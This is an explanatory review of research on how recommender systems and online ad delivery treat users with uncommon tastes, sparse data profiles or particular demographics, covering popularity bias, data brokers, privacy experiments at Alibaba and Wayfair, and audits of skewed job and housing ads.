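Researchers first noticed the problem in which items were recommended. Jannach, Lerche and colleagues (2015) found that some recommendation methods with good accuracy scores recommended mostly top sellers or drew on a tiny part of the catalogue. Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, then asked which users this affected most. They used MovieLens data and counted the 20% of films with the most ratings as popular. Their niche users were the fifth of users with the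 smallest share of popular films in their histories, and more than half of the films these users had rated were unpopular. Popular films made up more than 85% of the histories of the "blockbuster-focused" fifth, on average.

The researchers tuned four recommendation methods to similar accuracy and had each recommend ten films per user. They compared the films' average popularity with that of the films each group had rated:

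change = (popularity of recommendations − popularity of own films) / popularity of own films

Every method recommended films that were more popular than the users' own, and the change was largest for niche users. The formula exaggerates the contrast a little, because it measures percentage change and niche users start from a lower figure. A rise of 0.10 is a 200% increase from 0.05 but only a 50% increase from 0.20. But niche users also had the largest mismatch in the plain share of popular films. The study didn't measure whether they liked the recommendations.

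Abdollahpouri's niche users had rated more films than anyone else, partly because people who watch a lot of films eventually run out of popular ones. But Pan's mainstream score tends to be low for people with short rating histories, so the two studies' "niche" users are probably quite different people, even though both studies used the same MovieLens data. A remedy that works for one group may not help the other.

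Later studies measured accuracy. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (2019) used data from the music service Last.fm and found that the least mainstream listeners got significantly worse recommendations than the other groups. But the popularity formula gave different results for music than for films, which Kowald, Schedl and Lex attributed to the much larger number of artists to choose from. *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Book Recommendation* (2022) reports that most methods were less accurate for readers with niche or varied tastes. Popularity bias also affected readers of bestsellers, though to a different degree.

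### Age and gender

Differences between demographic groups are a separate question. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, found that several collaborative filtering methods were more accurate for dominant demographic groups. Ekstrand and a larger team followed with a fuller study of age and gender in 2018. *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness* (2021) repeated and extended that study, and found that recommendations were less useful for women than for men and got steadily worse with users' age.

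It also found that how much people used a service and how popular their choices were strongly predicted the quality of their recommendations. Both varied between demographic groups, so some of the gap in quality by age and gender may come from differences in use and taste. According to *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024), all but one of the personalised methods in a music study made popularity bias stronger for women.

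### Evidence that runs the other way

People with unusual tastes don't always get poor recommendations. The 2021 study of age and gender found that Last.fm listeners with mainstream tastes and those with unusual tastes both got good recommendations, while those in between got worse ones. This seems to conflict with Kowald's result from the same service. One possible explanation is that fans of an obscure genre often love the same few artists, so they have close matches among other listeners, while someone who likes an odd mixture of genres may have none.

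Recommenders don't always lean towards hits. In *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, a study mostly by Amazon Music researchers, Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026) tested a newer type of model that treats a person's history as a sequence and predicts the next item. On three of four datasets, including the MovieLens data that Abdollahpouri used, it mostly recommended items less popular than those in users' histories. The mismatch was modest. About 45% of a user's own items were less popular than the recommendation of median popularity, compared with 50% in a perfect match.

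The different model or the longer lists may explain the contrast with the 2019 study. Schirmer's team examined 100 recommendations per user instead of ten, and a longer list covers more of the catalogue. An average across all users could also hide niche users who still get too many popular items.

Promoting obscure items to everyone to help niche users can make recommendations match users' preferences less well. When the researchers did this in the experiment, the mismatch more than doubled on two datasets and clearly shrank on only one. Adjusting the popularity of recommendations up or down for each user reduced the mismatch by 4% to 16%, while overall popularity stayed roughly the same.

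### Do the tests themselves favour popular items?

All these accuracy scores come from offline tests, which use records of people's past behavior. Such a test counts a recommendation as right only if the person had already found the item, and people find popular items more easily. Suppose the lute enthusiast would love ten obscure albums but has come across only one of them, along with two famous ones. A recommender that lists the other nine obscure albums scores zero, while one that lists the two famous albums does well.

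Raj, Prateek and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Popularity Fails* that the histories recommenders learn from are heavily distorted by what a platform chose to show people and what was popular at the time. Li and colleagues add that people may rate popular items because others do, which makes their records a less accurate guide to their real interests. But popularity can also be useful evidence of quality, and Cañamares and Castells (2018) analyse mathematically how effective it is as a basis for recommendation in *Should I Follow the Crowd?*

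If niche users get good obscure recommendations that the test marks as wrong, their service is better than their scores suggest, and part of the measured gap isn't real. But the tests may also lead companies to choose models that recommend hits, because those models score well, and niche users would then get worse service than they could have had. The figures from Pan and colleagues can't separate these effects. Their finding that niche users need more training is harder to attribute to distortion in the test, because it comes from comparing users with themselves under the same test.

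Changing the training data can help recommenders rank less popular items better. Raj and colleagues build on a method that creates artificial user histories by picking items from a person's real history, strongly favoring the less popular ones. At one setting, it picks an item with 9 recorded users ten times as often as an item with 99. Their own version also balances groups of items, and it raised NDCG@10, a measure of ranking quality in the top ten results, by up to 69.8% for unpopular items. The gain was measured by item, so some of it may have gone to mainstream users who enjoy an occasional obscure film.

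Live experiments, such as those that remove personal data, avoid much of the problem because they show people new recommendations and record what they do.

### Recommenders that use language models

A language model can connect two lute albums by reading their descriptions, even if no listener has ever played both. Companies have started to use this ability. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 200 studies, mentions systems at ByteDance, Kuaishou and Amazon. Some systems use the language model to make recommendations directly. Others use it to turn descriptions into data for a conventional recommender, or to invent plausible user choices for items that few people have chosen.

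The clearest benefit is during cold start, when a system has too little data on a person or item to predict well. People with uncommon tastes should also benefit, since a recommender that can use descriptions depends less on finding similar people. But the review's discussion of bias and fairness doesn't treat them as a separate group, so it offers little direct evidence that they benefit.

Wang and colleagues report that off-the-shelf language models have a weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but that fine-tuning them on recommendation data strengthens it. This fits the result from Fedorova's team, whose recommender mostly suggested popular books after training on Goodreads data. A company that fine-tunes a model to improve its average accuracy may therefore lose some of the model's advantage for people with uncommon tastes.

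Users can't always get less popular recommendations by asking for them. Luo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs*, found that requests for a "diverse" list mostly produced popular films from other genres. With Alibaba's Qwen-max, the request raised the share of all niche films that appeared in at least one user's list from 1.3% to 5.8%, but with a small Llama model, it lowered the share from 3.6% to 2.7%.

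Luo and colleagues got better results with a more specific prompt that told the models whether each user leaned towards popular or niche items. With this prompt, Qwen-max recommended a wider range of niche films and was more accurate. Some of the improvement may come simply from telling the model more about each user.

Luo and colleagues also conclude that language models amplify popularity bias, but they compare prompts with each other, not language models with older recommenders, so their conclusion doesn't necessarily contradict the review. Their film results also provide almost no evidence about niche users, because only 9 of the 138,493 MovieLens users meet their definition of choosing popular films less than half the time. Their book data is more informative, with 7,672 niche readers out of 53,271.

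Wang and colleagues describe evidence that language models favour items near the start of the list they choose from, which isn't normally a problem for older recommenders. One remedy is to shuffle the list several times and combine the resulting rankings, which makes the results more stable but takes several runs of the model for each recommendation.

Language models can also respond to clues about who a person is. A model may suggest romances to women and action films to men, whether the user's gender is stated or inferred from a name. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that different lists aren't necessarily unfair, since people's preferences may really differ. A more useful question is whether one group benefits less from its list than another. A woman who loves obscure science fiction could be badly served by a stereotype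 even if it were accurate for women on average.

In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three language models repeatedly choose 10 posts from sets of 100. The posts came from 1,000 Twitter/X users whose demographic details were known from a survey. They measured whose posts the models selected but not how well the selections suited readers, so the study can't show whether readers with uncommon tastes got good recommendations.

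Even without any information about the authors, the models favoured longer, more negative posts and posts about news and social issues. Authors aged 65 and over were over-represented by 3.5 percentage points on average, probably in part because they wrote more about news. The study also gives strong evidence that the wording of a prompt matters. Men were over-represented by 11.5 points when the models were prompted for controversial posts, but there was almost no skew towards men when they were prompted for popular or engaging ones.

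## People about whom the system has little data

When an advertiser launches an ad, the platform has no record of how people respond to it. It has to show the ad to some people to find out, and it usually stops if too few of them click. Recommenders face a similar cold-start problem with new listeners. Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, describes a trade-off between learning and earning. The platform can show ads that have already done well, or it can use some slots to find out whether a new ad does better.

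If the new ad is bad, the people who see it during the trial bear the cost, and members of small groups are more likely to be among them. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, imagine a platform that needs 100 views in each group before it rejects a bad ad. If every view goes to a different person, then

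share of the group who see the ad = views needed / size of the group

If about 100 people in each group see a harmful ad, it reaches 33% of a group of 300 and 3% of a group of 3,000. The total harm is equal, but each member of the smaller group is ten times as likely to see the ad.

A group can be small because of where its members live, not only because of their race. Lambrecht and Tucker mention a lender with very high interest rates that targets its ads county by county. Blaine County, Nebraska, has 470 residents, so a trial of 100 views could reach about a fifth of them, while almost nobody in Los Angeles County would see the ad before the platform dropped it.

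One way to protect small groups from ads that nobody wants is to pool the data. If the platform judged the ad on both groups' responses together, 100 views would be enough for all 3,300 people, and about 3% of each group would see it. But pooling could also remove ads that only a small group wants. An ad for hive tools, for example, would probably fail a test on the general public, and beekeepers would then lose it too.

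### Ads beside Black and white names

In 2013, Latanya Sweeney reported in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* that Google searches for names typical of Black Americans were more likely than searches for names typical of white Americans to bring up ads for public records checks, including criminal record checks. An employer who looked up a job applicant might see such an ad and wrongly conclude that the applicant had a criminal record. Sweeney couldn't tell whether the advertisers, Google or the public's clicks caused the difference.

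To test whether slow learning could produce this kind of pattern, Lambrecht and Tucker ran their own ads on Google. They combined 62 first names with 14 common surnames, dropped three combinations that belonged to well-known people, and set up a separate campaign for each of the other 865. Every campaign used the same plain ad about federal government jobs, offered up to $10 a click, and ran for the same six weeks in 2019.

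| | Black names | White names |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly searches per name, before the study | 4,618 | 13,011 |
| Average views of the ad per campaign | 13 | 88 |
| Average click rate | 0.53% | 0.56% |
| Campaigns with a reported quality score | 74% | 95% |
| Campaigns still eligible to appear after six weeks | 22% | 11% |

People clicked the ad at almost the same rate beside Black names as beside other names, so its popularity doesn't explain why it lasted longer beside Black names. Google's quality score depends heavily on the expected click rate, and every campaign that received a score got a low one. The ad seems to have survived beside many Black names because Google hadn't yet recorded enough views to reject it.

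Thirteen views are weak evidence of how good an ad is. If 2% of viewers would click on it, it will get no clicks from its first 13 views about 77% of the time. If only 0.5% would click, it will get none about 94% of the time. After 88 views, those figures are 17% and 64%, so a lack of clicks is much better evidence that the ad is weak.

When Lambrecht and Tucker controlled for how often people searched for each name, the 11-point gap in eligibility shrank to less than 5 points and was no longer statistically significant. The gap was about 3 points among names with roughly 550 searches a month and slightly favoured white names among those with roughly 5,500, but neither difference was significant. These results support the slow-learning explanation, though they don't rule out a small gap with another cause. Competing bids explained only part of the difference, unlike in the same researchers'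 earlier study of science job ads, which cost more to show to women.

But an eligible ad may never be shown. It can appear if somebody searches for the name, and 108 of the Black-name campaigns had no views, compared with 16 of the white-name ones. The published percentages imply that 35 of the 96 Black-name campaigns still eligible had no views. Without the campaigns that had no views, the eligible shares are 19% and 11%.

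Over the six weeks, the ad probably appeared less often per search beside Black names than beside white names. The average Black name had about a third as many searches as the average white name, but only about a seventh as many views of the ad. This comparison is imprecise because Google gives search volumes only as rough ranges. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that weak ads last longer beside rare names than that people searching for Black names were more likely to see a weak ad.

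Slow learning may not explain everything that Sweeney found. Lambrecht and Tucker's campaigns competed with an average of 2.5 public records companies for each Black name and 2.0 for each white name. On average, each of these companies also got 18.3% of the available views beside Black names and 10.3% beside white names. Some of the companies may have targeted Black names deliberately, but the researchers had no access to their policies.

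### When a useful ad disappears

In a second study, Lambrecht and Tucker advertised a government page about employment law to people who searched for "discrimination" together with one of 12 religious terms. After one day, the ad had 18 views from searches about Jewish people and 20 from searches about Muslim people, and Google had given it a low quality score for both and no longer listed it as eligible for them. The ad remained eligible for "Christian", where it had 25 views and two clicks. It had at most two views for each of the other nine terms, and Google still listed it as eligible for all but one of them, which it marked as having too few searches.

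The study recorded only three clicks, too few to learn much about how people respond to such ads. But it shows that Google can reject an ad after about 20 views. It also shows that a minority in the population can be a large group in the data. There are far fewer Muslims than Protestants in the United States, but more people searched for information about discrimination against Muslims than against Protestants.

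This ad was useful, so fast learning was harmful. The people who searched for help most often were the first to stop seeing the ad, while those who rarely searched could still see it. Slow learning therefore hurts people when an ad is bad, but it can help them when an ad is good and gets few clicks.

### Missing and wrong profiles

Many advertisers buy the data they lack about people from data brokers, companies that combine public records, loyalty card data and web tracking into profiles and sell them. An advertiser might buy an audience of men aged 25 to 34, or of people interested in gardening. Someone the broker has left out of that audience can't see ads aimed only at it.

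Broker data can be both widespread and poor. *Auditing Offline Data Brokers* (Venkatadri, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2019) found that Facebook could link more than 90% of its American accounts to broker data. An ad-based check with 183 volunteers found that at least 40% of the details were not at all accurate. *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019) tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers.

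In one test, brokers tried to identify the sex of people in a survey panel from their browser cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a returning browser. Slides by Neumann and Tucker for *Data Deserts and Black Boxes* show that the brokers' accuracy ranged from 26% to 63%. Of the 14 brokers, 11 scored below 50%, the level the researchers expected from chance.

In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024) combined five field tests covering 15 data brokers and found that people with higher incomes or homes in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. Occupation, race, gender and household type often mattered too, but their effects varied between countries and between online and offline data.

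This is probably because poorer people leave fewer digital traces. Profiles were more accurate for people who spent more time online and owned more devices, and people from lower-income backgrounds did less of both. They form a data desert, a population about which commercial data are sparse, missing or wrong. Brokers differed in whom they covered, but which broker supplied a profile explained almost none of the variation in accuracy, so an advertiser probably can't solve the problem by switching brokers.

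Three of the same researchers had earlier measured how large such gaps can be, in *Measuring Biases in a Data Broker's Coverage* (Kaplan, Mislove and Sapieżyński, 2022). They used North Carolina's public voter records to get the names and addresses of 8,930 people in each of four racial and ethnic groups, with the same spread of ages in each group. They paid the data broker Experian $518 to add each person's age, then compared those ages with the voter records, counting an age as correct if it was within a year.

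| Voters | Correct age | Wrong age | No match |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 64% | 17% | 18% |
| Black | 59% | 20% | 21% |
| Asian | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 51% | 23% | 27% |

Income explains only part of this. Experian had the correct age for 67% of white voters in the areas with the least poverty and 45% of Hispanic voters in the areas with the most. But racial differences remained when Kaplan and colleagues accounted for age, gender and local poverty. In their model, a man of average age in an area with average poverty had a 40% chance of a missing or wrong record if he was white. The chance works out to about 55% if he was Hispanic. Younger people also had worse records.

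The test covered one service from one broker, and Experian didn't use that service for credit or housing decisions. The test also included only registered voters, who all have at least one official record. People who have never registered may be missing from broker files more often.

Tucker distinguishes sparse data from fragmented data. A person who rarely goes online has sparse data. A person who often moves house or changes phone number may leave plenty of data, but it can be fragmented, because brokers need a stable name, address, email or phone number to link it all to one person. In the United States, phone companies reassign almost 35 million numbers a year, so brokers can also merge two people's records by mistake. Tucker suspects that fragmentation causes many of the errors in poorer people's profiles, because wealth and education predicted mistakes about people's background better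 than mistakes about their interests.

None of this evidence is about uncommon tastes. A wealthy lute enthusiast with four devices may have a long, accurate profile with nothing about lutes, because no broker sells that category.

### When there is no prediction at all

Tucker's term for the most extreme case is "algorithmic exclusion", which happens when a system lacks the data to make any prediction about a person. To separate it from bias, she starts from a standard statistical equation:

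Y = Xβ + ε

In the equation Y = Xβ + ε, Y is what the system has to predict, such as whether someone will buy. X is the information about that person, β is the set of weights the system has learned from other people, and ε is the remaining error. Most debate about algorithmic bias concerns β. For example, a hiring model may give too much weight to a four-year college degree, which poorer applicants had less chance to get. Exclusion occurs when the person's information is missing from X, and better weights can't fix that.

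Tucker (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, compares a system that has little data about a person to satellite navigation in a tunnel. Even with a perfect map, it can't give directions without the car's location.

Missing predictions were common in the 2019 test of brokers. The panel had about 35,000 people, and 12 of the 14 brokers each predicted gender for fewer than 2,400 of them. But when a recommender or ad auction has no data about someone, it usually falls back on what most people like, so the lute enthusiast gets pop music and the beekeeper gets ads for running shoes. Strict exclusion therefore describes purchased audiences and credit scores better than social media feeds. Tucker also counts the campaigns on rare names as exclusion, although Google lacked data about the ad in those cases, not about the person.

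In the 2025 proposal, Tucker asks lawmakers to treat exclusion as a harm as serious as bias. She would add the word "exclusion" to an American bill that refers to "bias, discrimination, and other harms". Companies would have to check whose data are missing as well as whether their predictions are fair. A credit agency, for example, could tell applicants which missing records might have changed its decision. American credit scores usually count mortgage payments but not rent, so a tenant who has paid on time for ten years may still have little credit history.

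Statisticians can fill in missing values, usually by looking at similar people, but Tucker argues that there may be no record to fill in and that real systems often return nothing instead of an estimate. A more serious risk is that companies would make up predictions to avoid gaps. She argues that poor predictions at least give an auditor something to examine. But they can also be useless to the person concerned. In the 2019 test, the broker that supplied the most age labels, about 33,000, was right 17.8% of the time, about the same as chance.

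The proposal could also encourage companies to collect more data about people who don't want it collected. Tucker would exempt people who have chosen to leave no data, but a company may struggle to tell them from people who can't afford a smartphone. She has consulted for many technology companies, some of which would presumably welcome a reason to collect more. The proposal doesn't cover what a company should do once it finds that people are missing from its data.

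Tucker accepts that missing data can protect people. Someone may be safer if the police or immigration authorities can't make predictions about them, and a person with a high risk of illness may get cheaper insurance if the insurer doesn't know about it. She therefore limits her argument to predictions that benefit the person they are about. That limit is hard to apply to advertising, because the same profile can bring someone both useful offers and casino ads.

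### What happened when Alibaba stopped using personal data

The best experiments suggest that, at least for shopping, people who are already badly served would be worse off if companies didn't use personal data. This is evidence against the view that such data mostly helps companies exploit them.

*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, by Tianshu Sun and colleagues, describes an experiment with 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. For a random subset, the home page recommender stopped using personal data, including demographics and past browsing, clicks and purchases. It could still use information about products and sellers, so it mostly recommended popular products. The home page carried no paid listings, so advertisers' bids didn't affect the result.

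According to CKGSB (2024), Sun's business school, the number of different products on the home page fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and the top 1,000 products filled about 90% of the places. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same experiment, reports that the click rate fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Average home page sales per customer fell by 81%, from 1.363 to 0.257.

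Almost all sellers did worse on the home page, but small and medium-sized sellers lost the most. CKGSB reports that their sales fell by 90%, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

Sun and colleagues report that the damage was also greater for "niche" customers. According to USC Marshall (2023), another business school where Sun has worked, browsing and purchases fell most among women, newer customers and people in smaller cities and towns. CKGSB adds that customers with low purchasing power also suffered. Recommender research uses "niche" for people with uncommon tastes, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about them. It is good evidence that personal data helps some demographic groups and newcomers more than others.

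The total loss was also much smaller than 81%, because many customers used the search bar instead. Yuan and colleagues found that sales through search rose by 0.584 per customer, which offset 52.8% of the loss on the home page. They describe this as a 6.4% increase, which implies that search sales were about 9.1 per customer beforehand. Sales across the home page and search together fell by about 5%.

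Search helps people who know what they want. When the home page showed customers fewer products of a kind they had previously clicked on, they searched for those products more often and used longer, more specific phrases. A lute enthusiast can search for strings this way, but can't search for an album they have never heard of. Experienced customers adapted better, which may be one reason newer customers lost more.

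### Two years at Wayfair

Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) point out in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* that the Alibaba experiment ran for only seven hours. Their own experiment ran from January 2020 to December 2021 and covered 9 million customers of Wayfair, an American furniture retailer where Zuber works. One group saw products ranked by their browsing history, while the other saw a standard list of bestsellers.

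Customers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category. Both results suggest these customers found products that suited them better, and they are more convincing evidence of a benefit than a rise in clicks. Products from small and niche sellers were 15% more likely to appear near the top, and sellers earned up to 87% more from personalised placements than from bestseller lists.

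Personalisation may have costs for customers too. MSI's *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), a summary of an earlier presentation of the study, notes that tracking led people to buy more expensive items, but that Wayfair's profits came mostly from repeat purchases, which gives the company a reason to avoid disappointing people.

Privacy rules rarely ban personalisation altogether. More often they leave a company with a shorter or broken record of each customer. Apple's browser Safari, for example, may log people out of a site and clear their history there after seven days without a visit. Korganbekova and Zuber simulated the effect in several steps:

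1. They cut each customer's history to the most recent seven days.
2. They retrained Wayfair's ranking system on the shortened histories and produced the rankings that customers would have seen.
3. They used a model of shopping behaviour, fitted to data from the experiment, to estimate what customers would then view, click and buy.

With less data, the ranking system's accuracy fell by nearly half. Estimated consumer welfare, a measure in dollars of what shoppers gain, dropped from $25 to $18. The system fell back on popular products, so small and niche sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue, while larger ones lost little. The shoppers who cared most about price and found searching most burdensome lost the most. They either left sooner or bought something that suited them less.

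Korganbekova and Zuber found similar but larger effects from blocking tracking across websites. Google planned to block this tracking in its Chrome browser but has since abandoned the plan, which would have affected the 26% of Wayfair's visitors who arrived through ads.

These are estimates from a model, so they are less certain than the experiment's results. "Niche" here has yet another meaning, products that look unlike mass-market ones, and some of their buyers may have otherwise ordinary tastes. The study doesn't separately estimate the effect on people who mostly like unusual furniture.

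Wayfair's profits would have changed little in the simulation because goods from larger sellers are easier and cheaper to ship. A retailer could therefore lose much of its ability to serve price-conscious shoppers and have no strong financial reason to restore it.

Korganbekova and Zuber also tested a partial remedy. Their software uses a device's internet address and the way the person browses to guess which customer is using the device, even if nobody has logged in. In the simulation, it recovered up to 56% of the consumers' losses and up to 73% of the smaller sellers' lost revenue. But Shriver points out in *Discussion of “Balancing User Privacy and Personalization”* that if such guesses are very accurate, people have no effective privacy. Shriver also asks for more checks on whether the results depend on the model's assumptions.

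Other privacy methods keep people's raw data on their own devices, group similar customers together, or add random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual. Grouping and noise can both obscure the preferences of small groups. If 3,000 people like guitar music and 30 like lute music, noise that shifts each count by 10 hardly affects the first but changes the second by a third. A system that sorts customers into groups of 1,000 must group the 30 lute enthusiasts with 970 people who like something else.

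### Which data, and for what

Poorer people seem to lose out both when companies know little about them and when companies know a lot. Data brokers often have wrong profiles of them or none, and Alibaba's customers with low purchasing power suffered when the company ignored their data. But an accurate profile could help a payday lender find someone who is short of money.

The source of the data matters. Alibaba and Wayfair mainly used records of what people had done on their own sites, and there is strong evidence that those records helped customers. Data brokers build profiles from other sources, and some of their labels are no more accurate than chance. Restricting brokers would therefore probably harm poorer shoppers much less than stopping a shop from using its own records of their recent purchases. It might even help them, if lenders and casinos rely on broker lists to find vulnerable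 people.

The effect on the person also depends on what the data is used for. A furniture shop that uses a customer's history to rank sofas has a fairly clear interest in the customer liking the sofa, while a casino has no such interest in whether a gambler can afford to lose. Rules that limit particular uses of data could prevent some of the harm and keep most of the benefit, whereas a general limit on collection affects both.

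People with uncommon tastes probably have the most to lose from a general limit on tracking. A shopper who refuses all tracking gets a list of bestsellers, which may satisfy someone with mainstream tastes but contains almost nothing of interest to a lute enthusiast.

People might not have to give up much data to be served better. Newer customers were among those who lost most when Alibaba removed personal data, although Alibaba presumably had the shortest records of them. This may be partly because they were less skilled at searching, but the first few facts about a person may also be the most useful. If so, a music service could learn much of what it needs by asking a new listener to name three favourite albums, without tracking them for months.

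## Who is shown job, housing and education ads

A platform can have plenty of data about two people and still show a job ad to only one of them, even if the employer wanted both to see it. Researchers have studied this mostly with ads for jobs, homes and colleges, where missing an ad can matter more than missing one for shoes, and where American law limits discrimination. They targeted men and women, or Black and white people, in the same way, and then checked who saw the ads.

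Ads with neutral targeting can still reach some groups more than others, for two main reasons. The platform may predict that one group is more likely to respond, or other advertisers may make one group more expensive to reach.

### When the predictions differ

Suppose a warehouse bids $10 a click for a job ad and targets men and women alike. The platform estimates that 1.2% of men and 0.8% of women will click. Leaving ad quality aside, one showing is worth:

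- $10 × 1.2% = $0.12 if the viewer is a man
- $10 × 0.8% = $0.08 if the viewer is a woman

If the best rival ad is worth $0.10 in every auction, the job ad is shown to all of the men and none of the women. This happens even though the predicted rate for women is only a third lower, because each slot goes only to the ad that wins its auction.

Real audiences are rarely so one-sided, because predictions and rival bids vary from person to person. If the rival ad were worth $0.07 in half of the auctions, the job ad would reach half of the women and all of the men. If equal numbers of men and women were online, two-thirds of its audience would be men.

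The warehouse could win the auctions for both men and women by bidding $13 a click, which makes showing the ad to a woman worth $0.104. But at the runner-up's price of $0.10 a showing, a click from a man would cost about $8.33 and a click from a woman $12.50, so a system that minimizes the cost per click would tend to favor men.

### When one group costs more to reach

Skew can also arise when men and women are equally likely to click. Suppose a job ad has 1,500 chances a day to appear to men, at 5 cents each, and 1,500 chances to appear to women, at 6 cents each, because shops are competing for women's attention. If the platform buys the cheapest clicks first, the audience depends on the employer's budget:

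| Daily budget | Showings to men | Showings to women | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 1,200 | 0 | 0% |
| $100 | 1,500 | 416 | 22% |
| $165 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 50% |

The price gap is only a cent, but an employer with $60 to spend reaches no women at all.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, found that a Facebook ad for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics reached over 20% more men than women. The gap was widest among people in their prime working years. The small careers website they worked with ran the same ad in 191 countries and targeted all adults. It started with a maximum bid of $0.20 a click and raised the bid in 29 countries, mostly wealthy ones, where too few people had seen the ad after a week.

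Price may explain the gap. Data that the researchers collected separately showed that women cost more to reach than men, especially at the ages where the gap was widest. Records from an online retailer suggest why. Women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to buy something, so shops can afford to outbid a careers website for them. Lack of interest didn't seem to be the cause, since women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it. The gap also wasn't related to how well women did in education and employment in each country, which it might have been if Facebook's system had picked up local attitudes.

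Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* reports that clicks from men and women both cost about 12 cents, with a difference of a small fraction of a cent. That difference may be enough to skew who sees the ads if a system always buys the cheapest results first.

The click rates are weaker evidence of men's and women's interest than they seem. If women cost more to reach, the ad will mostly reach those with the highest predicted click rates, who may click more than men even if the average woman is less interested. In a small survey, Lambrecht and Tucker showed the ad to 152 Americans, and men and women said they were almost equally likely to click.

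Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the effect of competition more directly. They ran the same ad on Facebook, with the same targeting, at daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50. Men made up more than 55% of the audience at very low budgets and less than 45% at high ones. The pattern appeared whether they targeted all American users or random lists of phone numbers. Since only the budget differed, this is strong evidence that competition alone can skew an audience. It also suggests that a small firm may reach a smaller share of women than a large one with an identical ad.

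An employer can't easily correct the imbalance. When Lambrecht and Tucker tried to run separate campaigns for men and women, the platform rejected the ad because federal law doesn't allow job ads aimed at only one gender. Shops face no such rule, so they can still bid specifically for women.

### How a paired-ad audit works

Ali and colleagues used a method now known as a paired-ad audit to test whether an ad's content also affects who Facebook shows it to. The researcher runs two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding, and changes only the content. Both ads then face the same conditions, such as more men being online that day or rivals bidding heavily for women. Any difference in who sees them must come from how the platform treats the content, or from chance.

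A standard test checks for chance:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of one group, such as women, in the two audiences, s is the share in both audiences combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of viewers. A Z above about 2 would rarely arise by chance. If each ad reaches 2,000 people and the shares differ by 6 percentage points, Z is about 3.8. If each ad reaches only 200 people, the same difference gives a Z of 1.2, which could easily arise by chance.

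Facebook tells advertisers the gender of the people who saw an ad but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from location. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to build an audience of white voters from one group of areas and Black voters from another. When Facebook reported that somebody in Raleigh had seen the ad, the researchers could tell which group that person probably belonged to. They also ran each housing ad with the areas swapped, in case people in one city liked the ad more. About 10% of the showings took place outside the chosen areas and couldn't be used.

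Ali and colleagues advertised cheap and luxury homes, both to rent and to buy. Some of the ads reached an audience that was over 72% Black, but a plain ad linking to Google reached a similar audience at the same time, so that figure alone doesn't show steering. The ads for cheap houses for sale stood out because their audience was only 51% Black.

The main weakness of a paired audit is that it measures only the skew caused by the ads' content. If the high price of advertising to women keeps them from seeing either ad, comparing the two will not reveal that effect.

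### What Facebook responded to

With the same neutral targeting, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% men, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% women. Most of the difference came from the picture. When the ads had only a link and no picture or text, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad.

People's reactions might have caused this, if men clicked on the bodybuilder and Facebook then looked for more men. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. They used five pictures that would stereotypically appeal to men and five to women. Among all American users, the audience was 58% men for the ads with hidden "male" pictures and 44% men for those with hidden "female" pictures. Viewers couldn't tell the ads apart, so Facebook's software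 had almost certainly classified the pictures automatically.

The researchers then advertised 11 types of job, each with five different pictures, and ran all the ads for 24 hours. The audience for lumber jobs was about 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the audience for taxi jobs was 75% Black. These figures are for the researchers' own ads, and other ads for lumber jobs might have reached a different audience. But differences this large are unlikely to appear only with these pictures.

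### Jobs that need the same qualifications

Lumber companies and supermarkets want different skills, so Facebook could reply that its system was finding suitable applicants. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, removed that explanation by pairing jobs with similar requirements at employers whose workforces differ:

| Job | Employer or trade with more men | Employer or trade with more women |
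|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (98% men) | Instacart (over 50% women) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% women among all staff) | Netflix (35% women in technical jobs) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (17.9% women in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% women in jewellery shops) |

The match is imperfect, partly because the Domino's figure comes from a British report while the driver ads ran in North Carolina. But anyone qualified to deliver pizza should be about as qualified to deliver groceries.

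The team ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, spending up to $50 on each ad. They used neutral pictures, such as company logos, and asked the platforms to find people likely to apply. In all nine comparisons on Facebook, the ad for the employer with more women reached a significantly larger share of women. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine comparisons was significant, and barely so, which can easily happen by chance in nine tests.

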